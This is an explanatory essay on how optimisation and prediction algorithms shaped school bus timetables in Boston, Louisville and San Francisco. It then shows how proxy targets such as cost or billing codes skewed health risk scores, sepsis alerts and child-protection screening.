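A planner has to decide where children wait, which stops each bus visits, which runs each bus makes in a morning and when each school starts. Making all these decisions at once is too hard even for a computer, so programs make them in turn. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) built a program for Boston's public schools and describe it in *From School Buses to Start Times*. Bertsimas and Delarue extend it in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*.

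The program first assigns children to stops. For each school, it minimizes the number of stops plus a weight times the total walking distance. Every child must get a stop within their walking limit, and for a child with special needs the only permitted stop may be the front door. If the district sets a low weight, children walk further and the bus makes fewer stops. The Boston team wanted few stops because each one takes a good deal of time, even if only one or two children are waiting.

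The next step joins the stops into runs. Suppose a bus visits stops h(1), h(2), ..., h(n) and then the school. The program allows this run if the children fit on the bus and

(driving time from h(1) to the school) + p(h(2)) + ... + p(h(n)) ≤ T,

where p(h) is the time allowed for boarding at stop h and T is the longest permitted ride. The boarding time at h(1) does not count because nobody is riding yet. The program builds many such runs by starting from a random stop and repeatedly adding whichever stop lengthens the run least. It then selects a set of runs that covers every stop.

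The program then chains runs together, so that one bus can serve several schools. If the first school starts at time t(1) and the second at t(2), one bus can serve both when

t(1) + (drive to the first stop of the second run) + (duration of the second run) + (time to unload) ≤ t(2).

Most of the savings come from this step. The best runs for one school may be hard to combine with other schools' runs, so the Boston program draws up several sets of runs per school, some with fewer buses and longer rides, and chooses among them for the whole district. In tests on artificial districts, choosing from two sets per school instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20%.

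Chaining works only if schools start at different times. Many districts use three *tiers*, such as 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so a bus can serve up to three schools each morning. To choose the times, the Boston team gave every school a penalty for each possible start time, and every pair of schools a penalty that is low when one bus can easily serve both. The program searches for start times that minimise a weighted sum of these penalties. Almost any preference can be expressed as a penalty, such as later starts for teenagers or different closing times for rival schools, and the district sets the weights.

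The boarding time p(h) appears in both inequalities, so an error in it affects both the rides and the number of buses. The model uses fixed estimates of driving times, so it doesn't account for accidents. Bertsimas and colleagues concede that in practice some buses will always be late. They scheduled Boston's buses to reach school 10 or 15 minutes before the bell, although unloading may take only three minutes. The margin makes a delay less likely to spread to the bus's next run, but it also uses up time between runs and so may require more buses.

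### What Louisville told its vendor

Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that covers Louisville, Kentucky, had about 93,000 students in 2023 and too few bus drivers. In 2021 it hired the company AlphaRoute to compute start times and routes that would need fewer drivers. The new timetable began on 9 August 2023, the same day as a school choice plan that increased the need for drivers. The plan let students in West Louisville choose between a school near home and one further away, while students already enrolled could stay where they were, so the buses had to serve both the old and new boundaries. By one internal estimate, the choice plan alone would have required another 100 routes. Nobody had asked the plan's designers to check whether the district could transport everyone.

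The district later hired a consulting firm, Prismatic Services, to investigate what went wrong that day. Its report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program*, reproduces the form AlphaRoute used to ask for the district's objectives and constraints, with notes AlphaRoute added afterwards. The table gives the district's answers for the first scenario.

| Question | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
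|---|---|---|
| Seconds allowed per stop | "60?" | 30 |
| Extra seconds per student | "10?" | 5 |
| Minutes at a school before the next run | "probably 5-10" | 5 |
| Minutes between arrival and the opening bell | "15-20?" | 5 |
| Minutes between arrival and the dismissal bell | 15–20, ideally | 0 |
| Longest ride, in minutes | Formerly 60, since extended | 70, or 90 for magnet schools |
| High school students per bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

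For a run with 20 stops and 50 students, the district's figures give a boarding time of 20 × 60 + 50 × 10 = 1,700 seconds. AlphaRoute's give 20 × 30 + 50 × 5 = 850 seconds, about 14 minutes less. If the district's figures are right and the timetable has no spare time, a bus that starts on time falls 14 minutes behind on its first run, 28 on its second and 42 on its third. With a five-minute margin before the bell, it reaches its first school nine minutes after the bell. A 15-minute margin would have got it there just in time.

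The shorter times also change which timetables the program accepts. Suppose two schools start an hour apart, the bus needs 10 minutes to reach the first stop of its second run, and that run includes 25 minutes of driving. If boarding takes 14 minutes and unloading at the school takes five, the total is 54 minutes, so one bus can serve both schools. If they take 28 and 15 minutes, the total is 78 minutes, and the district needs another bus and driver. Prismatic Services concluded that, apart from the lower limits on students per bus, AlphaRoute's changes made it easier to cut the number of buses and probably harder to complete the routes on time.

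The form contains only AlphaRoute's notes, so it does not prove what went into the final program. The district's numbers were not measurements either. Prismatic Services took the question marks to mean that whoever filled in the form did not know what figures the district was using. The transportation department's staff might have known, but the department had almost no part in the planning. Thirty seconds may have been realistic and 60 too cautious, although the delays that followed make this less likely.

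The objective changed along with the parameters. The district wrote that it wanted to "increase overall efficiency in order to improve student experience", and gave as examples later starts for older students, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note begins "reduce bus count", then puts ordinary middle and high schools after 8 a.m. and gives *magnet schools*, which draw students from across the district, the earliest or latest times. Prismatic Services objected that this ignored crowding and long rides. The objection seems fair about rides but less so about crowding, because AlphaRoute also lowered the number of older students per bus. The goal of using fewer buses wasn't AlphaRoute's invention, since the district had hired it to deal with a driver shortage. But the note left out the district's reason for wanting efficiency, which was to improve students' experience.

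The district had used 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's July 2023 solution needed only 567 buses. But the buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, and some drivers worked 12-hour days. Of the district's 62 middle and high schools, 28 still started before 8:30, the earliest time that the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends. A program that minimises the number of buses does not take such results into account unless someone penalises or forbids them.

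One likely source of the extra miles was the decision to stop mirroring routes. Many districts mirror routes by having the afternoon run retrace the morning one, and Bertsimas and Delarue note that this is more consistent for students. AlphaRoute's staff believed that mirroring added 10% to the number of buses, and the district's representative allowed them to drop it. Prismatic Services estimated that as many as 90% of the new runs were not mirrored. A child could have different drivers in the morning and afternoon, and neighbours who rode to school together could come home on different buses.

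Louisville's timetable probably allowed too little time for the students who rode the bus, but its assumption about ridership was too cautious. The district appears to have given AlphaRoute a list of every student entitled to a seat, with no estimate of how many would ride, so the timetable reserved seats for students who stayed away. Prismatic Services describes a district that may assign up to 150 high school students to one bus because only a fraction of them ever ride. Anne Arundel County in Maryland has slightly more eligible students than Louisville and a larger area. It counted its riders, overbooked its buses accordingly and managed with 519 buses and three start times.

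### The first day and the argument about it

On 9 August, 68% of GPS-recorded morning bus arrivals came after the bell. The share was 45% at schools that started at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40. In the afternoon, 57% of arrivals came after dismissal, and 16% were more than 45 minutes late. Some of the afternoon lateness was planned, since the timetable let buses arrive up to 40 minutes after dismissal. The figures are approximate because the district had not set up the GPS zones around its schools properly, and about a tenth of the morning arrivals have no data.

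Chained runs could explain why lateness rose through the morning. Drivers had previously made two runs each morning, or three if they also served an early childhood school. Under the new timetable, 382 of 554 buses made three or more. But chaining cannot explain most of the lateness at 7:40, when most buses were on their first run. Either those runs took longer than planned or the drivers had trouble finding their way. Some drivers had new routes in unfamiliar areas, with direction sheets of more than 30 pages that left out the way from the depot to the first stop.

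The timetable was also more complicated than it needed to be. It had three main start times and six others. The extra times should have let some buses fit in another run, but only 17 did. The Boston team's simulations had already suggested that the gain would be small. In one artificial district, letting schools start at five-minute intervals in the middle of the morning reduced the fleet from 136 buses to 134.

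AlphaRoute blamed changes the district had made to the company's routing plan. It stated in August 2023 that the system contained 5,000 more stops than in early July, and that on some routes nobody had updated the travel times or adjusted the bus's later runs. The number of stops had risen from 33,363 to 38,389, about 15%. Drivers who had to make extra stops on an unchanged timetable would have run late even if the original boarding times were generous.

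Prismatic Services answered that district staff had needed at least some of the new stops to repair AlphaRoute's omissions. The July routes had largely left out two schools and about 1,500 students whom the choice plan allowed to remain at their old schools. Other students had a bus in only one direction. The firm's estimates for the various repairs add up to 5,018 stops, almost exactly the number in dispute. The match is not conclusive, because the categories may overlap and neither AlphaRoute nor the district could explain how many stops staff had added for each reason. The two accounts could also both be right, since the stops may have been necessary even if the timetable made no allowance for them.

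District staff had their own explanations. Some believed they had told AlphaRoute that buses could arrive 40 minutes before or after the bell only in exceptional cases, but in a draft sent in January 2023, AlphaRoute treated this as generally acceptable. Staff also told the school board that, according to their consultants, Louisville had the most complicated bus system in America, but Prismatic Services compared it with other districts and found nothing unusual. Staff had a stronger case that they lacked time to check the routes. They had expected routes for review in March and May and received the final version on 17 July. An AlphaRoute representative later said that version was meant to be only "about 80% complete". The coordinators who knew the streets then worked 35 days in a row to correct it. Several days before term began, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools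 where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

There were so many faults that only rerunning the program with the district's original figures could show how much the incorrect boarding times contributed. Correcting them would still have left the missing students without a stop, and adding those students would have made the runs even longer. The persistence of the delays suggests that the timetable itself was too tight, though staff shortages could have contributed. Trouble caused only by last-minute changes and confused drivers should have faded. In a December survey, 39% of principals at the schools with the latest starts reported that their last morning bus came more than half an hour after the bell, compared with 6% at the earliest schools. In January, investigators saw at least one late bus at 10 of the 12 schools where they watched the morning arrivals.

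Less optimistic assumptions, with longer boarding times and a wider margin, would probably have produced a timetable that needed more buses than the district could find drivers for. The district would then have learned, months before the start of term, that it could not combine its choice plan, its new start times and its smaller fleet.

### Boston kept the routes and dropped the start times

Boston had better results with a similar program. In 2017 its school district held a contest for better bus routes. The winners, the education news site K-12 Dive reported, were Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, doctoral students who worked with Dimitris Bertsimas at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their program needed 530 buses, down from 650 under the routes that district staff had drawn up by hand. To keep the transition smooth, the district took only 50 buses off the road in the first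 year, which saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

The district therefore ran about 70 more buses than the program required, on a timetable that already had a 10- or 15-minute margin at each school, and it didn't change its start times that autumn. It had plenty of slack to absorb any errors in the model's assumptions, while Louisville had much less. This doesn't prove that slack made the difference, since Boston also avoided Louisville's missing students and late delivery. But a district short of drivers has the strongest reason to use every projected saving and the least ability to cope if the program is wrong.

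The same team then turned to school start times, most of which Boston had set in 1990. The city had never carried out a plan to rotate them. About 74% of its high school students started before 8 a.m., although early starts harm teenagers' sleep and health. Elementary schools tended to start later in richer neighbourhoods (the correlation between household income and start time was 0.78). Poorer high school students were more likely than others to start before 7:30.

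In December 2017 the city's School Committee voted unanimously for a policy requiring start times to meet stated criteria. The team's plan would have cut the share of high school students who started before 8:00 from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students who finished after 4 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. But about 85% of schools would have had new start times, with a median change of one hour. Parents, community groups and city councillors protested, and two weeks after the vote the district announced it was shelving the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. Bertsimas and colleagues described this as a delay to allow for new weights and constraints, but the district never put the plan into effect.

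One explanation is that the model left out the disruption of changing a school's start time. A public consultation had produced four goals: later high schools, earlier elementary schools, priority for schools with many special education students, and savings to spend in classrooms, all to be achieved equitably. If an elementary school moves from 8:30 to 7:30, its parents may have to rearrange their work and childcare. The change does not count against the first two goals, because the school is not a high school and already finished before 4 p.m. The district had asked parents and staff to score start times from 1 to 7, but a parent's score for 7:30 does not show how hard it would be to switch from 8:30.

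The method could have handled this, since the team's technical appendix lists a cost for departing from current start times among the possibilities the team explored with the district. That cost cannot have had much weight in a plan that changes start times at 85% of schools. This suggests that the mathematics was adequate but the objective was wrong, or at least incomplete.

Another explanation is that better-off families blocked a fairer plan. They had more to lose because they already had the better start times. Schools with many disadvantaged students also had lower survey response rates. Bertsimas and colleagues lean towards this view when they contrast an agreed standard with "the political whims of special interest groups". They also warn that when districts change a few schools at a time, the most vocal and best connected may benefit most.

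Their figures show that the old timetable was unequal, but not who protested or how the new one would have affected poor families. A parent with fixed shifts and no money for childcare could find an hour's change harder than a lawyer would. The team admitted that some schools had too few responses for the survey to establish whether parents at different incomes want different hours for their younger children. Both explanations may be partly right, since a plan can be fairer once everyone has adjusted and still cause serious hardship before then. But the scale of the disruption is well documented, while the evidence about who stopped the plan is indirect.

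Asking the program to satisfy everyone would not have worked, because parents and staff disagreed even within a single school, though they generally preferred starts between 8:00 and 8:30. The team calculated that each extra point on its measure of community satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. The district had to decide whose inconvenience to accept. The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district, and officials considered several scenarios before choosing one.

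### San Francisco let officials run the search themselves

In December 2020 San Francisco's chief of operations asked Delarue for help with school start times. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by autumn 2022. The city's schools used as many as 18 different start times. Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

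The researchers now wanted to show officials many schedules that would not greatly increase the cost of buses, rather than find the single best one. They replaced Boston's detailed model of bus costs with a much simpler approximation, which produced a schedule in tens of seconds instead of half an hour. They narrowed more than a septillion possible schedules to a few thousand reasonable ones and made them searchable through a Google spreadsheet. According to UVA Darden, officials ticked boxes for the constraints they cared about and the tool returned the best options. Officials could see what a constraint ruled out, change their minds and try again without waiting for the researchers.

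The paper justifies this with a simple model of two teams, officials and researchers. Only the officials know what the district needs and only the researchers can solve the optimisation problem, so each team often has to wait for the other. In the model, letting the teams work more independently helps more than making either of them faster, so a district gains more from a better interactive tool than from a better algorithm.

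Louisville's planners had no such tool. AlphaRoute had told the district that the work would take a lot of back and forth, but its updates in early 2023 consisted mainly of proposed start times and charts of the number of buses on the road. One message mentioned "longer time on bus for students" without giving the number of students affected or the added time. Officials could not use these updates to judge a trade-off or try a different one.

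By April 2021 San Francisco had chosen 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30 as its school start times. The schedule gave many neighbouring elementary schools the same finishing time so that their teachers could train together, a need that outsiders could easily miss. All 133 schools switched that year, and the district saved more than $5 million a year on buses. SFUSD's *School Start and End Times for 2025-26* still lists the three times.

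Evidence that families liked the change is weaker. The paper's abstract refers to a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff in 2022, and UVA Darden reports that a majority approved. *Surprise?* (2023), a student research poster from the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports 6,304 responses, so the larger figure may be the number of people invited. The average rating was 3.26 on a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is very satisfied. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98. UVA Darden describes the respondents as elementary school parents and staff, which would leave out the families of the teenagers whom the law was meant to help. The survey shows no general revolt, unlike in Boston, but it does not show that most groups were pleased.

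Two cases are not enough to establish whether interactive optimisation made the difference, because San Francisco differed from Boston in other ways that could explain its success. Boston could respond to protest by keeping its old start times, while San Francisco had to change the start time of any middle or high school that broke the new law. San Francisco's schools were also teaching online in 2020–21, so many families had no morning journey to disrupt when the district announced the new times, and they would have had to set up new routines in the autumn anyway. The researchers had also learned from Boston, so they might have handled the politics better even without interactive optimisation.

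The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that Boston's problem was not a lack of precision in its optimisation. San Francisco used a cruder model of bus costs than Boston and still got a schedule that it could adopt.

It is less clear whether the spreadsheet gave the people affected by the schedule a say in it. UVA Darden describes it as a tool for policymakers. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, write that principals, parents and transport coordinators also used such tools, and they attribute Boston's failure to stakeholders who felt excluded. If officials alone used the spreadsheet, it could have improved their decision without addressing that exclusion.

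Drossman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could take over the researchers' part of the exchange. They simplified San Francisco's problem to 10 schools and three start times, which allows 3^10 = 59,049 schedules. One language model played a stakeholder, such as a principal, with a hidden formula that scored every schedule. Another had to work out the stakeholder's preferences, run the optimisation and propose schedules. Across nearly 3,500 conversations, the stakeholder got the best possible schedule 65% of the time. With only one exchange, the figure was 17%, even though the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. Chatbots with tools designed for the task did better than general-purpose ones, but the gap was smaller with newer models.

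The experiment supports the case for exploration, because people often cannot list their requirements until they see a proposal that violates one. But its task was easier than Boston's, because each simulated stakeholder had fixed preferences and did not negotiate with anyone else. Real parents may not know how much an earlier start matters to them until the district proposes one, and a schedule that suits them may be one that their neighbours are protesting against.

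## What goes wrong when an algorithm predicts a substitute for what the institution wants?

The planners in Louisville and Boston could count buses, but a hospital that wants to find the patients who need the most care has no direct measure of need. Its records contain diagnoses, test results and bills, so someone has to choose a recorded outcome as the target variable, and that outcome may differ from what the hospital wants to know.

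### How a goal becomes a target variable

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) defines *problem formulation* as translating a real-world problem into a prediction task. For example, a bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people may train a model to predict the probability that an applicant will miss a payment. Missing a payment is an imperfect measure of creditworthiness, since a borrower who pays one instalment late may still repay the whole loan.

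In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. They describe choosing target variables and proxies as uncertain work that leaves a lot to the team's discretion. They argue that whether people consider a project fair often depends as much on these choices as on the finished model.

Convenience strongly influences which substitute an algorithm predicts. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that health care providers collect much of their data to support insurance billing, so costs are readily available. Predicting a patient's costs instead of their health follows naturally from these records, though a researcher may think it naive.

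*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a method from the social sciences to check such choices. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as need, teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. A *measurement model* links the construct to things people can observe, and the link always involves assumptions. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Accurate predictions on new data show only that the model predicts its target, so they do not establish construct validity.

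A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a model that rated teachers on changes in their students' test scores. It gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score probably reflected something else.

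The cost of care looks plausible as a measure of need, since sicker people generally cost more. This is called *face validity*, and it is the easiest test of validity to pass. Cost has weaker *content validity*, which requires a measure to capture everything it is meant to measure and nothing else, because cost reflects access to care as well as health. A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not vary with unrelated things, and *predictive validity* if it predicts related facts that did not go into it, such as a patient's blood pressure.

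Agreement with other measures of the same construct, called *convergent validity*, can make a flawed measure seem sound. The court risk score COMPAS, for example, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

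Let H be a patient's number of chronic conditions, as a simple measure of need, and let C be the cost of their care next year. Suppose that each condition costs a(g) for a patient in group g, so that

C = a(g) · H.

If a(g) is the same for everyone, ranking patients by cost also ranks them by need, and cost is a perfect proxy. Now suppose that a(1) is larger than a(2). The ranking then puts a patient from group 1 above a sicker patient from group 2 whenever

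1 < H(2) / H(1) < a(1) / a(2).

For example, a clinic has six candidates for three places in an extra-care programme. Patients who live nearby cost $2,000 per condition, while those who live far away cost $1,200 because they miss appointments they cannot reach.

| Patient | Home | Chronic conditions | Cost next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near | 8 | $16,000 |
| B | Near | 7 | $14,000 |
| C | Near | 6 | $12,000 |
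| D | Far | 9 | $10,800 |
| E | Far | 8 | $9,600 |
| F | Far | 7 | $8,400 |

Ranking the six patients by perfectly predicted cost gives the places to A, B and C, but ranking them by need would give the places to D, A and E. The sickest patient is left out and the healthiest is included. More data would not help, because the predictions are already exact. A common fairness check would not detect the problem either, since patients with the same predicted cost have the same actual cost wherever they live. But at a cut-off of $12,000, a patient who lives nearby must have six conditions to qualify, while one who lives far away must have ten.

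Random errors in the cost figures would also put some patients in the wrong order, but they would not consistently favour one group. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with the heights people report on dating websites. Both men and women exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more, so averaging many profiles does not remove the error.

### Health costs in place of health needs

Large American health systems and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for *high-risk care management*, which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial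 algorithm works, but this team had its inputs, predictions and objective, as well as data on the patients' later health.

The data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

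The algorithm nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but they could not determine from their data how much each contributed.

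In the paper's best-known result, removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The result shows the size of the problem, but no hospital could achieve it in practice, because the swaps used health records from the year the algorithm was predicting. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the models predicted cost and 26.7% if they predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

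Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment but hardly corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. The inputs and training method stayed the same, so the choice of target had caused most of the gap. The test used past data, so it does not show that any patient received different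 care.

Cost was an understandable target, because one purpose of these programmes is to save money. But they mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might therefore do better to predict the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. Using any of these targets also requires assuming that the patients in greatest need will benefit most from the programme, which depends on how its effect varies between patients.

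### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A target can also depend on whether staff notice a problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that repeatedly scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff to high scores. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

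Epic defined sepsis by billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised them. A case that everyone missed would normally have counted as no sepsis. A university researcher told the institute that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

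*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations, using clinical criteria for sepsis instead of billing codes. It measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported.

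At the alert threshold, the Epic Sepsis Model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, but only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. The model still did better than chance, because it caught 33% of sepsis cases, while flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18%. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings.

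A model can appear to predict sepsis if its inputs reveal that a doctor already suspects it. The original Epic model, for example, used antibiotic orders as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they included only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance, and the model caught only 20% of cases. In about 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

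Jenna Wiens, the study's senior author, concluded in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicions. This may explain only part of the last drop in AUC, because less information of any kind is available earlier in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so the difficulty of predicting earlier could account for more than half of its drop. Either way, the Epic model gave Michigan's doctors little information they did not already have.

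*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reported Epic's reply that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. Epic (2021) had earlier pointed to an independent study in which its warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. A warning might help by prompting a busy doctor to act on an existing suspicion of sepsis. That would be a reason to use the model, but not evidence that it detects sepsis before doctors do.

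### What the newer sepsis models achieve

Epic released a second version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022 and adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). Hospitals can tune this version to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

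The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new one. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians reacted, depending on the health system.

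The study's definition of sepsis still depended partly on clinicians' decisions. It counted an infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so it left out any case that nobody treated. The hospitals were also acting on the new model's alerts during the study, and an alert could lead a doctor to order the tests and drugs that made the patient count as a sepsis case. This would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues think this effect was limited, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new model.

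The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available. The study excluded 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan for this reason, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The threshold needed to catch 60% of the included cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

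Even a model with a high AUC can raise many false alarms. Most studies take each patient's highest score, which measures whether the model ever flagged the right people, but nurses need to know whether the current alert means that sepsis is coming soon. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied both standards to 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, where the second version was running without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.86 when judged by patient, with six false alerts for every true one, but 0.62 when judged by individual prediction over the next eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues found higher AUCs, from 0.75 to 0.85, in a similar test over 12 hours, perhaps partly because the Boston-area hospitals had not tuned the model.

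Three rival systems, COMPOSER, Sepsis Watch and the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, generally have better reported accuracy than Epic's second version. The figures come from separate studies, so differences between hospitals may explain some of the gap. Results also depend on how researchers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy and warning time of one locally trained model varied considerably with the definition. A hospital that compares two products by their published AUCs may therefore be misled if the studies defined sepsis differently.

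### Predicting an agency's own decisions

Child protection agencies face a similar problem, because much abuse happens out of sight. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which computes a score from 1 to 20 using county records, to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county wants to know which children are in danger, but it can only train a model on events that somebody recorded. The first version predicted whether, within two years, a child would be reported again if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would be placed in foster care if it did. The county later stopped predicting new reports and kept predicting foster care placement.

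Both targets depend on what other people do. A new report requires a teacher, doctor or neighbour to call the county, and a placement requires caseworkers and a court to act. Suppose officials remove children from poor families more readily than from rich ones when the danger is the same. A model that predicts placements perfectly will then give the poor families higher scores. Unlike in the hospital example, the error here harms the group that gets more of the institution's attention.

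*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, argued that design decisions in the tool were policy choices, even when they looked technical. For example, the tool gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child, and it uses records of past contact with jails and behavioural health services, which parents cannot change. The county maintains that the score only informs staff, who decide whether to investigate. Having staff decide limits the harm a wrong score can do, but it does not show that placement is a good measure of danger.

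The tool's developers offered more direct evidence in a 2020 study led by Rhema Vaithianathan, which found that children with high scores also had more hospital visits for injuries. The tool was not designed to predict hospital injuries, so this tests its predictive validity and suggests that the score reflects some real danger. It is weaker evidence about fairness, because a score can be related to injuries overall and still overstate the danger in some families.

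### How to compare proxies

Some proxy is unavoidable, because no hospital can observe need directly and no county can observe all abuse, but some proxies can be better than others. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients with the same inputs and changed only the target. The table compares the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
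|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, so accuracy alone cannot identify the right one. But the table shows what a hospital gives up by changing targets. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs captures about 40% more illness and nearly doubles the share of Black patients, but captures about a quarter less of total costs. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three models' performance as similar, but an insurer concerned only with total costs might not consider that a small loss. Predicting avoidable costs captures more of total costs than predicting chronic conditions does, and more illness than predicting the usual target, total costs.

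The comparison also needs a measure that none of the models used as a target. Like cost, the count of chronic conditions depends on access to care, since patients who cannot reach a doctor may never get a diagnosis. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results depend less on doctors' judgement, although someone still has to take them. Among patients with the same score from the original algorithm, Black patients were sicker by these measures too, which makes it hard to attribute the racial gap to how the researchers counted illnesses.

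Collecting new data, instead of relying on old billing records or arrests, does not guarantee a better proxy. Many American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with the VI-SPDAT, a vulnerability questionnaire that a caseworker spends about an hour going through with each person. Liu and colleagues report that evaluations found that it could miss some people's vulnerability and that some groups had worse outcomes. Its developer has since said that cities should phase it out.

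Comparing proxies sometimes reveals a disagreement about the goal. A hospital has reason to predict avoidable costs if it wants fewer emergency admissions, but chronic conditions if it wants to control long-term illness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such differences openly as questions of value, because those affected by a system find it harder to take part when the dispute seems mathematical.

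## Why can an accurate prediction fail to improve outcomes?

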